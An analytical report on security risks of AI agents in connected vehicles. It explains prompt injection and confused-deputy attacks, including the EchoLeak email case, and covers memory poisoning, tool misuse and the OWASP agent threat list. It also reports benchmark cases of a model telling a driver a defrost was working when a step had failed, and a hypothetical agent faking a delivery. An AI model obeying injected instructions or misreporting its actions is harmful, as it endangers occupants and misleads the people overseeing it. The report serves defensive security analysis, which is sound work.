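# Security risks of autonomous AI agents in cyber-physical transport systems

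## How transport systems work, and what an AI agent adds to them

In a cyber-physical system, software senses and moves physical things, so a false input can cause physical harm. Cars, drones, trains and ships are examples, as are the control centres that direct traffic. Manufacturers have recently begun to add AI agents to these systems. An AI agent is software built around an AI model that pursues a goal over several steps, using memory, tools or other agents. It might plan a journey from a spoken request, find a charging stop, or propose how a car should behave in traffic. The security risk is that an attacker could mislead the agent and so influence what the machine does or what its occupants believe.

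Research on vehicle security covers forged signals, tampered electronics and stolen access, while research on AI security covers models that misread text, invent information or follow instructions they should ignore. Eslami and Yu (2025), in *Security Risks of Agentic Vehicles*, argue that neither field covers an agent inside a vehicle, because vehicle security assumes components with fixed behaviour and AI security focuses on chatbots and office software. Most published work concerns road vehicles, so the connected car is the best example of how the parts of a transport system fit together.

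### The layers of a connected vehicle

A car that drives itself, even partly, relies on sensors. Mercedes-Benz (2026) lists up to 10 exterior cameras, 5 radar sensors and 12 ultrasonic sensors on cars that run its MB.OS operating system. Many automated vehicles add lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, and navigation depends on GPS. A sensor responds to whatever physical signal reaches it, so an attacker can mislead it without breaking into the car. Eslami and Yu give the examples of altered traffic signs, false lidar returns and forged GPS signals.

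Data fusion combines the sensor readings into one picture of the road that shows where the lanes run, what the nearby objects are, and how fast they are moving. This helps when a single sensor is faulty, because its readings conflict with those from the others. It helps less, and can produce a consistent but wrong picture, when false signals agree with each other or when only one kind of sensor can observe something (radar cannot read the words on a sign, for example).

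The planning software uses that picture to choose a route, then a manoeuvre such as a lane change, then an exact path and speed. An attacker can mislead the planner without changing its code. If the attacker corrupts the map, for example, the planner will send the car the wrong way while working as designed.

Electronic control units, small computers spread through the car, turn the plan into steering, braking and engine power. They exchange messages over internal networks. The best known is the Controller Area Network, or CAN bus, which Bosch introduced in 1986. *Securing automotive data flow* (Wu, Fung and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 77 studies, explains that one unit broadcasts a message to all the others, and each uses the message's identifier to decide whether to process it. Nothing in the message proves who sent it, so an attacker who reaches the bus, for instance through the diagnostic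 port or a Bluetooth connection, can send a false brake signal. Other networks in the car serve the wipers, the driver-assistance functions or the entertainment screen, and gateways connect them all. The gateways are attractive targets because they link the parts of the car that have an internet connection to the parts that control the brakes.

V2X is radio communication between a vehicle and other vehicles, roadside equipment or networks. V2X messages can warn a car about a hazard its own sensors cannot yet detect. An attacker who impersonates a legitimate sender can broadcast a false warning or congestion report, and many vehicles may react to it at once.

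The outermost layer is the manufacturer's cloud, the servers that hold maps, relay commands from the owner's phone and send out new software. Mercedes-Benz can update all the software in its cars over the air, including driving assistance, and its cloud collects data from about 15 million vehicles. The main danger at this layer is a malicious update, because one compromised server could send it to a whole fleet.

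Researchers have mostly studied these layers one at a time, which is Wu and colleagues' main complaint about their field. But attacks cross layers. A compromised cloud service can start an update that reaches the brake control units, and an unchecked radio message can change what the car does next.

### Language models, agents and prompt injection

A large language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to continue a passage plausibly. This ability lets it answer questions, summarise documents and write commands for other software. A vision-language model also accepts images, so it can describe a street scene or read a road sign. Both kinds of model only produce output, which has no physical effect until other software acts on it.

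An AI agent combines a model with a program that runs tools for it. Tools are functions such as setting the temperature, searching for restaurants or entering a destination. Suppose a driver says she is cold and would like to eat somewhere on the way. The program sends her words to the model with a list of available tools. The model responds with tool calls to turn up the heating and search for restaurants. The program runs both and returns the search results to the model, which picks a restaurant and calls the tool for setting a new route. This loop continues until the model's output indicates that the task is done. The agent has memory if the program also saves text, such as a note that she dislikes motorway food, and includes it in the model's input later.

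Agents differ a good deal in how much of this they do alone. Eslami and Yu rate agency from 0 to 5, on a scale separate from the better-known one for driving automation.

In the restaurant example, the model received the manufacturer's standing instructions, the driver's request, the saved note and the search results as a single sequence of text, in what engineers call the context window. Ordinary software keeps instructions and data apart. A conventional navigation program, for example, simply displays a restaurant's description, even if the description contains an instruction. A language model doesn't have this separation. It has learned to follow instructions that appear in its text, and a sentence in a restaurant listing is part of that text. In prompt injection, an attacker exploits this by placing text where the model will read it, so that the model treats it as an instruction.

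Developers can mark the source of each passage and train the model to give some passages priority. But the marks are part of the same input sequence as the passages, and the trained behavior may fail on wording that the training did not cover. The CAN bus has a loosely similar weakness, because a receiving unit acts on a message without proof of who sent it. Engineers can fix the CAN weakness by adding a cryptographic signature. A signature helps less with language, because a genuine sender may unknowingly pass on hostile text.

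Researchers call an attack indirect prompt injection when the hostile text comes from a web page, an email or another program instead of the user. *Agent2Agent Threats in Safety-Critical LLM Assistants* (2026), a paper on in-car assistants, treats this as a "confused deputy" problem, in which the agent has legitimate authority from its user but uses it for the attacker because it mistakes the attacker's instructions for the user's. The paper's clearest real case comes from office software, a vulnerability in Microsoft's Copilot assistant known as EchoLeak. The attacker sent an email to the victim, who did not have to do anything careless. When the victim later asked Copilot a harmless question, Copilot retrieved the hostile email along with the ordinary ones.

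An agent therefore gives attackers a new way into a vehicle, through plain language, and leaves the existing ways in through the older layers open. The agent also depends on those layers. If someone forges the traffic data, an agent that reasons from a summary of traffic conditions will reason badly, and Eslami and Yu stress that this can happen even when the agent itself has not been compromised.

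### The assistants now in cars

The AI products drivers can buy today are mostly voice assistants that use a language model. The main evidence for what these assistants can do comes from the manufacturers' own web pages, which are promotional but fairly specific about functions.

BMW says it is the first carmaker to build Amazon's Alexa+ technology into its vehicles. BMW Group's *A Milestone for Human-Vehicle Interaction* describes the technology as a large language model and says drivers no longer need predefined commands. They can ask where a famous painting hangs and then ask for directions there, and the assistant starts the route guidance. It also plans journeys with several stops and operates vehicle functions. According to the trade site eMove360, the assistant launched in Germany in the new iX3 in mid-April 2026. Existing iX3 cars have been receiving it by software update since the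 end of May, and further models are due to follow from the second half of the year, according to BMW Group's *Milestone in in-car speech interaction thanks to AI integration* (2026).

Mercedes-Benz's *The new MBUX generation and the MBUX Virtual Assistant* (2026) describes MBUX as the first in-car infotainment system to integrate multiple AI agents. The assistant chooses the agent that suits the context. It draws on Google Maps data, can start navigation or music, and has what the company calls short-term memory. It includes Google Cloud's Automotive AI Agent, which Google built using its Gemini models (Google, 2025). According to the motoring site carsales, the assistant in the CLA model combines AI from Google and Microsoft and treats a remark like "I'm too cold" as a request about the temperature.

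Volkswagen's design, as the company described it in 2024, is more cautious. Its own assistant, IDA, controls infotainment, navigation and climate. IDA first checks whether the driver wants a vehicle function, a destination or a different temperature, and it forwards only questions it cannot answer to ChatGPT, anonymously. Volkswagen states that ChatGPT never gains access to vehicle data. *Agent2Agent Threats* calls IDA "powered by ChatGPT", which misleadingly suggests that ChatGPT controls vehicle functions. In Volkswagen's account, ChatGPT answers questions about topics such as football and tourist sights, and a separate system controls the car's functions. An injected instruction that reached ChatGPT in this arrangement would have no vehicle function to call, although it could still make the assistant give false answers.

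None of these three companies describes an assistant that steers or brakes. *Agent2Agent Threats in Safety-Critical LLM Assistants* lists climate, windows and lighting as the vehicle functions that production assistants can already control. An assistant limited to these functions can still distract a driver. The paper cites research in which drivers' attention remained impaired for up to 27 seconds after a voice interaction ended, long enough to travel several hundred metres in a town.

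Cabin and driving functions may not stay separate. At the Auto China show in 2026, Volkswagen Group announced an onboard AI agent for every vehicle on its Chinese electronic architecture, starting in the second half of that year. In the next version of that architecture, from 2027, it plans to combine intelligent driving and cockpit control in one system with agentic AI. The plans do not specify how much authority the agent would have over driving. Mercedes-Benz already runs infotainment and automated driving under one operating system, though sharing an operating system does not by itself give the assistant access to the steering.

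Less is public about robotaxis, the driverless taxis that companies such as Waymo operate. In 2024, Waymo published research on EMMA, a model built on Google's Gemini that turns camera images into a planned path. It has since described a vision-language model as one component of its driving system, meant for rare and confusing scenes. It is unclear from either account how much that component's output can affect a taxi's driving.

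### How attackers have reached real vehicles

The best-known vehicle hack is still the 2015 attack on a Jeep Cherokee. The attackers moved through the layers roughly in textbook order, connecting remotely, reaching the CAN bus and then manipulating functions that included braking and steering. Later hacks have tended to be simpler, and many have involved the servers that cars connect to more than the cars themselves.

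Industry figures support this, though with large reservations. Upstream (2026), in *Ransomware Attacks on Automotive and Smart Mobility More Than Doubled in 2025*, counted 494 publicly reported incidents worldwide in 2025. Attackers used telematics (the car's data link to its maker) and cloud systems in 67% of them, and 92% of the attacks were remote. Upstream sells security products to carmakers, so it gains from alarming numbers. Its count also covers the whole industry, not just attacks on vehicles or AI. Ransomware made up 44% of the incidents, and the largest incident of the year was serious but did not involve a compromised car; it stopped a European manufacturer's production and office systems for weeks. Perhaps the most relevant case in the release is from mid-2025, when attackers got into a remote command system through the companion app, locked owners out of their cars, took control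 of ignition and door locks, and demanded a ransom.

A flaw in Subaru's Starlink service shows how little an attacker may need to know about cars. In *Hacking Subaru*, Curry (2025) recounts how he first examined the customer app and found it well secured. He and a fellow researcher, Shubham Shah, then looked for websites meant for Subaru's employees and found an administration portal. Its password reset did not check that the person asking owned the account, and its second login step was enforced only in the browser, not on the server. Once inside an employee's account, they could look up customers in the United States, Canada and Japan by licence plate, or by surname and postcode. They could start, stop, lock, unlock and locate a car, and read a year of its past positions, accurate to within five metres.

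Curry tested this on his mother's car, where he found about 1,600 recorded locations, and on a friend's car, with her permission. The two researchers added themselves as authorised users of the friend's car and unlocked it remotely. She received no notification of either step. They reported the flaw late on 20 November 2024, and Subaru had fixed it by the following afternoon. Curry says that nobody had exploited it maliciously.

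Wu and colleagues open their survey with this case and write that it let attackers "remotely control vehicles". Curry's account supports that for locks and ignition, but not for steering or braking. The Jeep hack therefore gave attackers deeper physical control, though the Subaru flaw had a wider reach. The friend's car unlocked because a valid account had sent a valid command, with no forged signal anywhere in the car. Curry's explanation is that the industry routinely gives its employees very broad access and relies on trust. An AI agent with permission to unlock doors or change a route has the same kind of access, and prompt injection could let an attacker use that access without first stealing anyone's account.

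## AI-assisted control and agentic control

An AI agent with permission to unlock a car or change its route may act at once or have to ask the driver first. Misleading the agent is enough for an attacker to succeed, unless the driver must also approve the action.

In AI-assisted control, the AI provides information or proposes actions, and a person decides each action that affects safety. In agentic control, an AI agent chooses the steps towards a goal, and its choices take effect without a person approving each one. To tell which kind a system uses, it helps to ask who chooses the next step, who can stop it, and whether they have time to do so.

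Suppose an assistant suggests leaving the motorway at the next exit. The driver has perhaps a minute to decide, and she can reject the suggestion by ignoring it. If an agent instead sends a lane change straight to the car's planning software, the agent has made the decision, and the driver can only cancel it by steering or braking. At 50 km/h a car covers about 14 metres every second, so it travels about 42 metres if she needs three seconds to notice and react. Other actions leave her far more time. For example, she can reverse a changed destination many minutes later, provided she notices it.

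The answers can differ between actions in the same car. An assistant might set the temperature without asking but need confirmation before switching on the high beams.

### Driving automation and agency

SAE International, a standards body for vehicle engineers, grades driving automation in cars from level 0 to level 5. At level 0 the person does all the driving, though the car may give warnings or brake briefly in an emergency. A level 1 car helps with either steering or speed, and a level 2 car with both, while the driver supervises throughout. At level 3 the car drives itself in certain conditions and the driver may stop watching the road, but must take over when the car requests it. A level 4 car doesn't need a person to take over as long as it stays within set limits, such as one mapped city, and a level 5 car can drive itself without such limits.

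This scale covers who does the driving, but not who worked out what the passenger wanted. *Agentic Vehicles for Human-Centered Mobility* (Yu and Frank, 2025) distinguishes autonomy, which concerns what to do and how to do it, from agency, which concerns why to do it and what else could be done. On a trip to the airport, an autonomous car handles the lanes and speeds, while a car with more agency might find out that the flight is cancelled and suggest going home.

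Eslami and Yu rate agency on six levels, which they adopt from earlier work on agentic vehicles:

- Level 0, reactive tool: follows fixed rules without memory or planning, like a standard driver-assistance alert.
- Level 1, assisted agent: interprets the situation and makes recommendations, but cannot plan on its own or use tools.
- Level 2, task agent: carries out a limited task in several steps towards a goal the user has set, with memory for that task and access to some tools.
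- Level 3, contextual agent: adapts its objectives to circumstances, weighs goals against each other and coordinates several tasks, using a richer memory.
- Level 4, collaborative agent: negotiates goals and shares information with other agents, and keeps a lasting memory for its role.
- Level 5, general agent: sets goals of its own, uses tools across many domains and revises its own plans and objectives.

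An assistant that finds a restaurant and sets the route to it is roughly at level 2. The two scales are independent, because any combination of high and low is possible:

| | Low agency (0–1) | Higher agency (2–4) |
|---|---|---|
| A person drives or supervises (SAE 0–2) | Lane-departure warning | Assistant that plans a trip and books a charging stop |
| The car drives itself (SAE 4) | Robotaxi that drives to a fixed destination | Robotaxi whose agent changes the trip when the passenger's plans change |

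The risks are less independent than the definitions, and Eslami and Yu's severity scores generally rise along both scales.

The agency scale has two weaknesses. It bundles abilities that do not always occur together, so a system with years of stored preferences but no tools fits none of the levels well. It also rates an agent's abilities rather than what it is permitted to do in the vehicle. A level 4 agent might negotiate restaurant bookings but have no influence on the driving, while a level 2 agent could have access to the brakes. A high agency level is therefore not enough to make control agentic, and the questions about choosing and stopping are still needed.

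### Three designs

In the simplest design, the assistant only advises. It reads traffic reports and suggests a route or warns of ice, but the driver controls the car. Even if false information makes its advice badly wrong, the assistant can affect the car's movement only through the driver.

In Eslami and Yu's design, AI agents contribute to driving decisions but have separate roles. The Personal Agent handles all conversation with the user. If a passenger says he is late for a train and gets carsick easily, it turns this into explicit goals, such as an arrival time and a preference for gentle driving. It may consult map servers, charging services or its memory of earlier trips, but it may not propose a manoeuvre. The Driving Strategy Agent combines the goals with summaries of the traffic, V2X messages and the rules of the road, and proposes behaviour such as a lane change, a following distance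 or a route.

The proposal then goes to the safety check, a fixed program with no memory and no AI model, which compares it with rules on collision distances, acceleration, road geometry and traffic law. The safety check can approve the proposal, return it for revision or substitute a more cautious one. The conventional planning software receives the proposal only after this check and turns it into movement. No single part can interpret the passenger's wish, devise the manoeuvre and authorise it. Eslami and Yu decided against a coordinating agent above the other two because they thought it would give attackers another target without making the car safer.

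Eslami and Yu tested parts of this conceptual design with a language model, Llama 3.1, but not in a car. They concede that the two agents might share memory or hardware in a real product, which would create connections that their diagram leaves out.

Control in this design can be AI-assisted or agentic, depending on whether a person or the car is driving. When a person drives, the agents mainly supply help and summaries, so control is AI-assisted. When the car drives itself, the agents' output feeds the control software without a person approving it, so control is agentic. The safety check doesn't make this control AI-assisted. It can block a dangerous manoeuvre, but it only applies its own rules, and a proposal to drive smoothly to the wrong place can satisfy all of them.

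The third design replaces most of this with one trained model that takes camera images and produces steering, braking and acceleration commands. Waymo's EMMA research model is similar but produces a planned path instead of direct commands. A model that produces direct commands issues new ones several times a second, with no written goal or named manoeuvre for anyone to examine. A person can take over the wheel but can't approve what the model does. Engineers can still limit the commands, for instance by capping the steering angle at high speed. But a check that uses only a single steering command has less information than one that also uses the planned manoeuvre, such as a lane change.

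### Hard cases

A robotaxi with no language model drives without anyone approving its manoeuvres, so its control isn't AI-assisted, but it would be misleading to call it agentic.

A self-driving taxi takes a destination from the passenger and works out lanes and speeds, but it doesn't reinterpret what the passenger wants or use outside tools. Driving across a city could still count as pursuing a goal over several steps, and Eslami and Yu's scale doesn't settle whether that makes the taxi agentic, because level 0 excludes planning and level 1 describes systems that make recommendations. "Conventional automation" is a better name, and it also fits a model that only maps images to commands. The distinction matters in practice because an attacker can fool such a taxi with forged sensor signals but can't hijack it through written instructions to a language model, since it doesn't have one.

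When a driver follows every instruction from her navigation assistant, her control is formally AI-assisted, since she makes each turn herself and would refuse to enter a road that is visibly blocked. Her judgement protects her from dangerous turns, but she can't see whether a traffic jam reported ten kilometres ahead exists. The assistant therefore in effect chooses the route, and her judgement hardly protects her from a false one.

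A drone might send a camera image to a vision-language model, request a safe landing spot, and descend to the one the model returns. This landing is under agentic control, although the model answers only one query and would rank low for agency by itself, because the drone's program and the model together pursue a goal in several steps and the answer takes effect without approval. If a remote pilot has to confirm the spot first, the landing is AI-assisted. A pilot who can only abort the descent provides less protection, and how much depends on the radio link and the drone's descent speed.

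The last case is a Driving Strategy Agent that only makes proposals, but whose proposals are nearly always approved. If the safety check approves them, control is agentic at any approval rate, because no person is involved. If a person approves them, control is formally AI-assisted, but the approval rate alone can't show whether the person is really judging the proposals. The proposals may be good, or the person may have stopped reading them. A better test would be to include some deliberately bad proposals and count how many the person rejects.

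### Distraction and the driver's approval

*Agent2Agent Threats in Safety-Critical LLM Assistants* argues that drivers are poor approvers because they are busy driving and may confirm requests they would otherwise question. In support, it cites a 27-second figure for lingering distraction, which comes from University of Utah research on the voice systems of ten 2015 cars, done long before cars had language models.

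*Talking to your car can drive you to distraction* (Strayer, Cooper and colleagues, 2016) reports a test of 257 drivers aged 21 to 70 with clean driving records, each assigned one of ten cars. They drove a 2.7-mile loop in a residential part of Salt Lake City with a 25 mph speed limit. On one lap they only drove. On another they used voice commands to call contacts, dial numbers and, in most of the cars, tune the radio. On a third they solved arithmetic problems while memorising words, a task that set the top of a five-point workload scale. Throughout, a small red light flashed at the edge of their vision every three to five seconds, and they pressed a switch on their thumb when they saw it. They then took the cars home, practised for five days and repeated the test.

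The voice systems averaged 3.34 on the scale and ranged from 2.37 to 4.57. Older drivers found them more demanding than younger drivers did, and systems that were hard to use on the first day were still relatively hard after the practice. Drivers also remained impaired for up to 27 seconds after finishing a task, according to *Measuring Cognitive Distraction in the Automobile III* (Strayer, Cooper and colleagues, 2015). Even the least distracting systems left drivers impaired for more than 15 seconds, according to a Business Wire press release from AAA, the American motoring organisation whose foundation published the report.

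These findings are solid evidence about attention but weaker evidence about approval, because nobody in the study had to judge an agent's proposal. The loop test also did not measure crash rates, so *Agent2Agent Threats* overstates the findings when it cites them as evidence of a significant increase in crash risk.

It is also unclear how well the numbers apply to today's assistants. The older systems often misrecognized speech or required exact phrases, and a language model should cause less of that frustration, but some of the load would probably remain. In earlier laboratory work that Strayer and colleagues describe, an experimenter secretly typed in what drivers said, so the speech recognition made no errors. Listening to messages was still about as demanding as a phone call, at level 2 on the scale, and composing replies raised the load to level 3. Answering yes or no is easier than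 composing a message, though a driver who takes the question seriously still has to think about the answer.

Moving the question to a screen can draw drivers' eyes away from the road. *Assessing the visual and cognitive demands of in-vehicle information systems* describes tests by Mehler and colleagues in two 2013 cars. Drivers looked away from the road longer and more often with manual controls than with voice, but they rated the voice systems as more demanding.

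An attacker could also exploit the approval step. Eslami and Yu describe a threat in which the attacker manipulates the context so that the agent repeatedly asks for confirmation, until the driver gives rushed or inconsistent answers. The agent then treats those answers as the driver's real wishes. They identified this threat by analysis and did not test it on drivers. If they are right, adding confirmations could make a car less secure, and it would be better to require them only for the few actions where a refusal matters.

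### Ambiguous requests and CAR-bench

Approval also depends on the agent asking the right question at the right moment. *CAR-bench* (Kirmayr, Stappen and André, 2026) tests this in a simulated car. Kirmayr and Stappen work at BMW's research division, so the tasks reflect what a carmaker expects of an assistant. The agent has 58 tools, including navigation, charging, windows and email, and must follow 19 rules, such as checking the weather before opening the sunroof. A second language model plays the driver.

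The original test had 100 ordinary tasks, 90 tasks from which the researchers had removed a tool or information that the agent needed, and 50 tasks with an ambiguous request. In the ambiguous tasks, the agent should first look for the answer in the car's data, such as the driver's saved preferences, and ask the driver only if that fails. Each model attempted each task three times, and the strictest score counts only tasks that it solved every time, which is a sensible standard for something people will use every day.

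On the ambiguous tasks, GPT-5.2, the best model in the paper, solved 42% on every attempt and 70% at least once. The remaining 28% of tasks, which it solved only on some attempts, could mislead a carmaker, because a single successful trial would suggest that the assistant can handle them. GPT-5 solved 36% on every attempt and 68% at least once. Kirmayr and colleagues attributed about 90% of GPT-5's persistent failures on these tasks to acting before it had gathered the necessary information.

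Newer models have not clearly done better without help. On the project's leaderboard, Kirmayr and colleagues list Claude Opus 4.6 first on ambiguous tasks, with 46%. In *TRACE*, an August 2026 report by a team led from Xiaomi, Wu, Zhang and colleagues measured 39.3% for GPT-5.5 and 48.2% for GLM-5.2 on a slightly enlarged set of tasks.

The same team then raised these scores to 94.6% and 83.9% without retraining either model. A separate agent compared successful and failed attempts and wrote reusable guidelines, and the assistant consulted the relevant ones at every turn. But the agent had learned from the same public tasks on which the team reported the scores. A competition hosted in July by IJCAI (2026), an AI conference, was a fairer test because it used 30 hidden tasks. There the guidelines raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 50% to 70% across all task types. However, 30 tasks is a small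 sample, and the result doesn't show how much of the gain came from ambiguous requests.

The scores don't translate directly into a rate of dangerous mistakes. An agent also fails an ambiguous task if it asks the driver something it could have looked up, which is annoying but may be harmless. The simulated driver made errors too, and Kirmayr and colleagues estimate that these alone lowered GPT-5's score on the ambiguous tasks by eight percentage points when it had to succeed five times out of five. They add that a production car would normally back up the agent's rule-following with fixed checks on safety-critical actions. The test also includes no attacker, so it measures how often an assistant goes wrong when everyone is cooperating.

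Response time is a further obstacle. In the January tests, GPT-5 took about 23 seconds per call, and one request may need several calls. A car at 50 km/h travels more than 300 metres during one call. Such delays are tolerable for planning a charging stop, but they rule out consulting the model about a manoeuvre already under way.

In one of the project's worked examples, a driver approves an action and still doesn't get what she wanted. She asks the agent to open the sunroof without specifying how far, and her saved preference is halfway. The agent checks the weather, finds rain and a temperature of −9 °C, and asks whether she still wants the sunroof open, without mentioning how far it will open. She confirms, and the agent opens it fully because it never looked up her preference.

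False reports are harder for a driver to catch. Wu, Zhang and colleagues describe a test in which a driver asks the agent to defrost the windscreen. The rules require a higher fan speed, but the researchers have removed the fan control. Without the guidelines, GPT-5.5 switches on the defrost anyway and tells the driver that it is working, without mentioning the missing step. With them, it explains that it can't set the fan and leaves the defrost off. When GPT-5.5 runs without the guidelines, the driver has no reason to object because her only account of what happened comes from the agent.

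Some developers may hand the approval to a language model instead. This would avoid interrupting the driver, but an attacker could try to mislead that model too. *From Intent to Action* (September 2026) is a benchmark of 202 scenarios for testing how well language models authorise spoken commands in a car.

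## How the risk changes as agents gain autonomy

Memory, tools, planning and the authority to act on a user's behalf all make an agent more useful, but each gives attackers a means of attack that a simpler assistant doesn't have. For example, if an assistant keeps notes between conversations, a single sentence planted by an attacker can mislead a driver for months rather than in just one conversation.

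These routes also combine. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026), a review of 66 studies, describes how a hostile input can change an agent's reasoning and lead it to alter its memory or call a tool. The tool can then change something in the outside world, and the agent later observes that change and uses it in further reasoning.

### What each ability exposes

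In memory poisoning, an attacker plants false or hostile content in the agent's stored memory. *Agentic AI* (2025), a threat guide from the non-profit software security foundation OWASP, gives the example of an attacker who repeats a false pricing rule to a travel-booking agent until its memory lists charter flights as free. The agent then books them without payment. The harm can occur long after the attacker has gone, so a driver who gets a strange route in June has no reason to connect it with a message her car's agent read in March.

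An attacker can use an agent's tools to do damage without exceeding the agent's permissions. In one of OWASP's examples, an attacker tricks a booking system into reserving 500 seats instead of one. Combinations of tools are harder to control than single tools. A carmaker may reasonably let an agent read the car's position and send messages, but an agent with both tools can send the position to a stranger.

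An agent also usually acts through someone else's account, with that account's permissions. OWASP warns that agents can inherit excessive permissions from a user's session or a service's credentials. Suppose a car's agent has all the owner's permissions, and a parking attendant asks it to unlock the glovebox. If the software checks only whether the agent may do this, the attendant gets the owner's access. This is a version of the confused deputy problem in which the person giving the instruction has fewer permissions than the agent carrying it out.

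Planning reduces the attacker's work. An attacker must supply every command to misuse an assistant that only carries out single commands, but an agent that plans can work out the steps itself once it has accepted a false goal. OWASP also describes a gradual attack, in which the attacker adds small sub-goals and the agent drifts away from its original objective while its reasoning still looks logical.

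Even without an attacker, an agent may pursue its objective by means that its developers would have forbidden. One of OWASP's examples is an unreliable report that an AI drone in a military simulation treated its operator's abort command as an obstacle. The US Air Force colonel who told this story in 2023 later said that he had misspoken and that it was a thought experiment.

Attackers gain more routes when an agent works with people and other agents. They can flood the person who approves its actions with requests, or forge a message between two agents. In joint guidance, the US cyber security agency CISA and five other national agencies also attribute new risks to agents' autonomy and interconnectedness (CISA, 2026).

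### The fifteen OWASP threats

OWASP numbers its threats, and Eslami and Yu use the same numbers. The transport examples here are illustrations, not reported incidents.

| Threat | Transport example |
|---|---|
| T1 Memory poisoning | A planted note says that the driver always prefers one charging company. |
| T2 Tool misuse | Hidden text makes the agent book a charging slot at every station on the route. |
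| T3 Privilege compromise | A parking attendant's temporary access never expires, so he can unlock the car next week. |
| T4 Resource overload | A flood of requests delays the agent's answer until the car has passed its exit. |
| T5 Cascading hallucinations | The agent invents a road closure, plans around it and then saves the detour as a usual route. |
| T6 Intent breaking and goal manipulation | Text in a calendar invitation changes the agent's idea of where the passenger wants to go. |
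| T7 Misaligned and deceptive behaviours | A delivery agent judged on punctuality skips a stop and reports the parcel as delivered. |
| T8 Repudiation and untraceability | After a crash, the logs show a lane change but not which agent proposed it. |
| T9 Identity spoofing | A message that appears to come from the fleet operator sends a robotaxi to a false depot. |
| T10 Overwhelming the human | A drone supervisor receives dozens of requests a minute and approves them unread. |
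| T11 Unexpected remote code execution | The agent writes a script to process trip data and runs an attacker's code with it. |
| T12 Agent communication poisoning | A forged message tells the car's route agent that a tunnel is full of smoke. |
| T13 Rogue agents | A compromised agent at a port keeps sending lorries to the wrong gate. |
| T14 Human attacks on multi-agent systems | A user passes a refused request between agents until one assumes that another has approved it. |
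| T15 Human manipulation | The assistant tells the driver that a toll is overdue and shows her a fraudulent payment link. |

The December 2025 edition of OWASP's guide adds abuse of the protocols that agents use to communicate (T16) and compromised suppliers (T17). The guide leaves out general software flaws, which OWASP covers elsewhere.

The evidence for these threats is uneven, and little of it comes from vehicles. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025), which announces a separate OWASP list of the ten main risks, states that the risks are not theoretical and names a case for six of them. All six cases involve office, coding or general-purpose assistants. The announcement's example of an agent using its tools destructively, the coding assistant Amazon Q, is weaker than it sounds. According to OWASP's threat guide, an attacker got a destructive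 instruction into a published update, but the instruction failed to execute as intended.

Baek and colleagues looked more closely at 22 studies that had tested attacks and published code, data or other materials. Most of the attacks targeted prompts, memory or tools, usually in a single agent. Threats that involve people, complex groups of agents or long periods received less testing, though Baek and colleagues caution that this describes only their selection, not the whole field. In that selection, the experimental evidence is stronger for memory poisoning and tool misuse than for human manipulation or rogue agents.

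### Eslami and Yu's severity scores

Eslami and Yu rated all fifteen threats for vehicles on four dimensions:

- Safety impact: the effect on the vehicle's safety and control.
- Stealth: how difficult the attack is to detect.
- Persistence: whether the effect survives from one session to the next or spreads through memory.
- Distortion of meaning: how far the attack changes the agent's goals or its understanding of what the user wants.

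Each rating is low (1), medium (2), high (3) or critical (4), and the total is the sum of the ratings. A total of 4 to 7 is low severity, 8 to 10 is medium, 11 to 13 is high, and 14 to 16 is critical. Eslami and Yu repeated the scoring for six cases, pairing both manually driven and autonomous vehicles with agents of low, medium and high agency.

The averages in the next table are not in their paper. They follow from its printed scores by simple arithmetic.

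| | Low agency | Medium agency | High agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory poisoning, manual vehicle | 4 | 9 | 12 |
| Memory poisoning, autonomous vehicle | 7 | 12 | 15 |
| Average of all fifteen threats, manual | 5.5 | 9.3 | 11.6 |
| Average of all fifteen threats, autonomous | 8.2 | 11.6 | 13.5 |
| Average safety impact alone (1 to 4), manual | 1.0 | 2.0 | 2.9 |
| Average safety impact alone (1 to 4), autonomous | 2.0 | 2.9 | 3.6 |

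Memory poisoning gets the lowest rating on all four dimensions in a manual vehicle with low agency, where the agent has little influence and the driver is in charge. At medium agency, its total rating more than doubles. Persistence rises most, from low to high, presumably because the agent now keeps notes that outlast the trip. At high agency, all four ratings are high.

An autonomous vehicle reaches the same total of 12 with only a medium-agency agent. With a high-agency agent, memory poisoning is rated critical on every measure except stealth, which stays at high. The safety check offers limited protection because a needless detour based on a false memory breaks none of its rules.

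Across all fifteen threats, going from low to high agency in a manual vehicle adds about 6 points, while automating a low-agency vehicle adds fewer than 3. At face value, adding a powerful agent to an ordinary car increases the risk more than adding self-driving to a car with a simple assistant. Going from low to high agency is two steps, but the step from low to medium alone adds 3.8 points, which is still more than automation adds.

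Agency adds more to the total score than automation does only because Eslami and Yu judge that it makes attacks harder to detect, longer-lasting and more distorting. On safety impact alone, automating a low-agency vehicle adds one point, and so does raising a manual vehicle from low to medium agency. Someone who cares mainly about crashes would therefore have less reason to consider agency a bigger concern than automation.

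### Problems with the scores

Two printed totals don't match their ratings. For memory poisoning in an autonomous vehicle with low agency, the ratings are medium, low, low and medium, which add up to 6, but the printed total is 7. If the total is the mistake, correcting it leaves the threat in the low band. For remote code execution in a manual vehicle with high agency, the ratings add up to 14, but the printed total is 13. Another of the paper's tables has the same four ratings with the correct total of 14. Correcting the total moves the threat from high to critical and makes it the only critical threat in any manual vehicle.

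One of Eslami and Yu's main conclusions is that threats to the agent's reasoning dominate the top of their scale. Yet remote code execution, a familiar software security problem in which an attacker gets their own program to run, has the highest score in autonomous vehicles with medium agency and ties for the highest at high agency. Ten threats are critical at high agency, and only five of them are among the reasoning threats that Eslami and Yu name. The rest involve tools, permissions, identities, code and messages between agents. Conventional security may well be insufficient for these vehicles, as Eslami and Yu argue, but their scores suggest that it remains about as important as protecting the agent's reasoning.

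The paper's claim that autonomous operation "amplifies every threat category" is also too strong. Across fifteen threats at three levels of agency, the total is higher for autonomous vehicles than for manual ones in 37 of 45 comparisons, the same in six and lower in two. The two lower totals are both for overwhelming the human, which drops from 8 to 7 at medium and high agency. The totals for human manipulation are the same for both kinds of vehicle at every level.

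Adding ranks causes larger problems. It treats the step from low to medium as equal to the step from high to critical, and it lets an attack's stealth compensate for a lack of harm. An attack that disables the brakes once and is noticed immediately could be critical for safety and low on the other dimensions, for a total of 7, which counts as low severity. A well-hidden and permanent distortion of the driver's music preferences could reach 13, which counts as high. The scale also has no zero, so a threat that can't occur still scores 4. Eslami and Yu themselves write that memory poisoning is possible only in systems that maintain some state, which the simplest assistants don't do.

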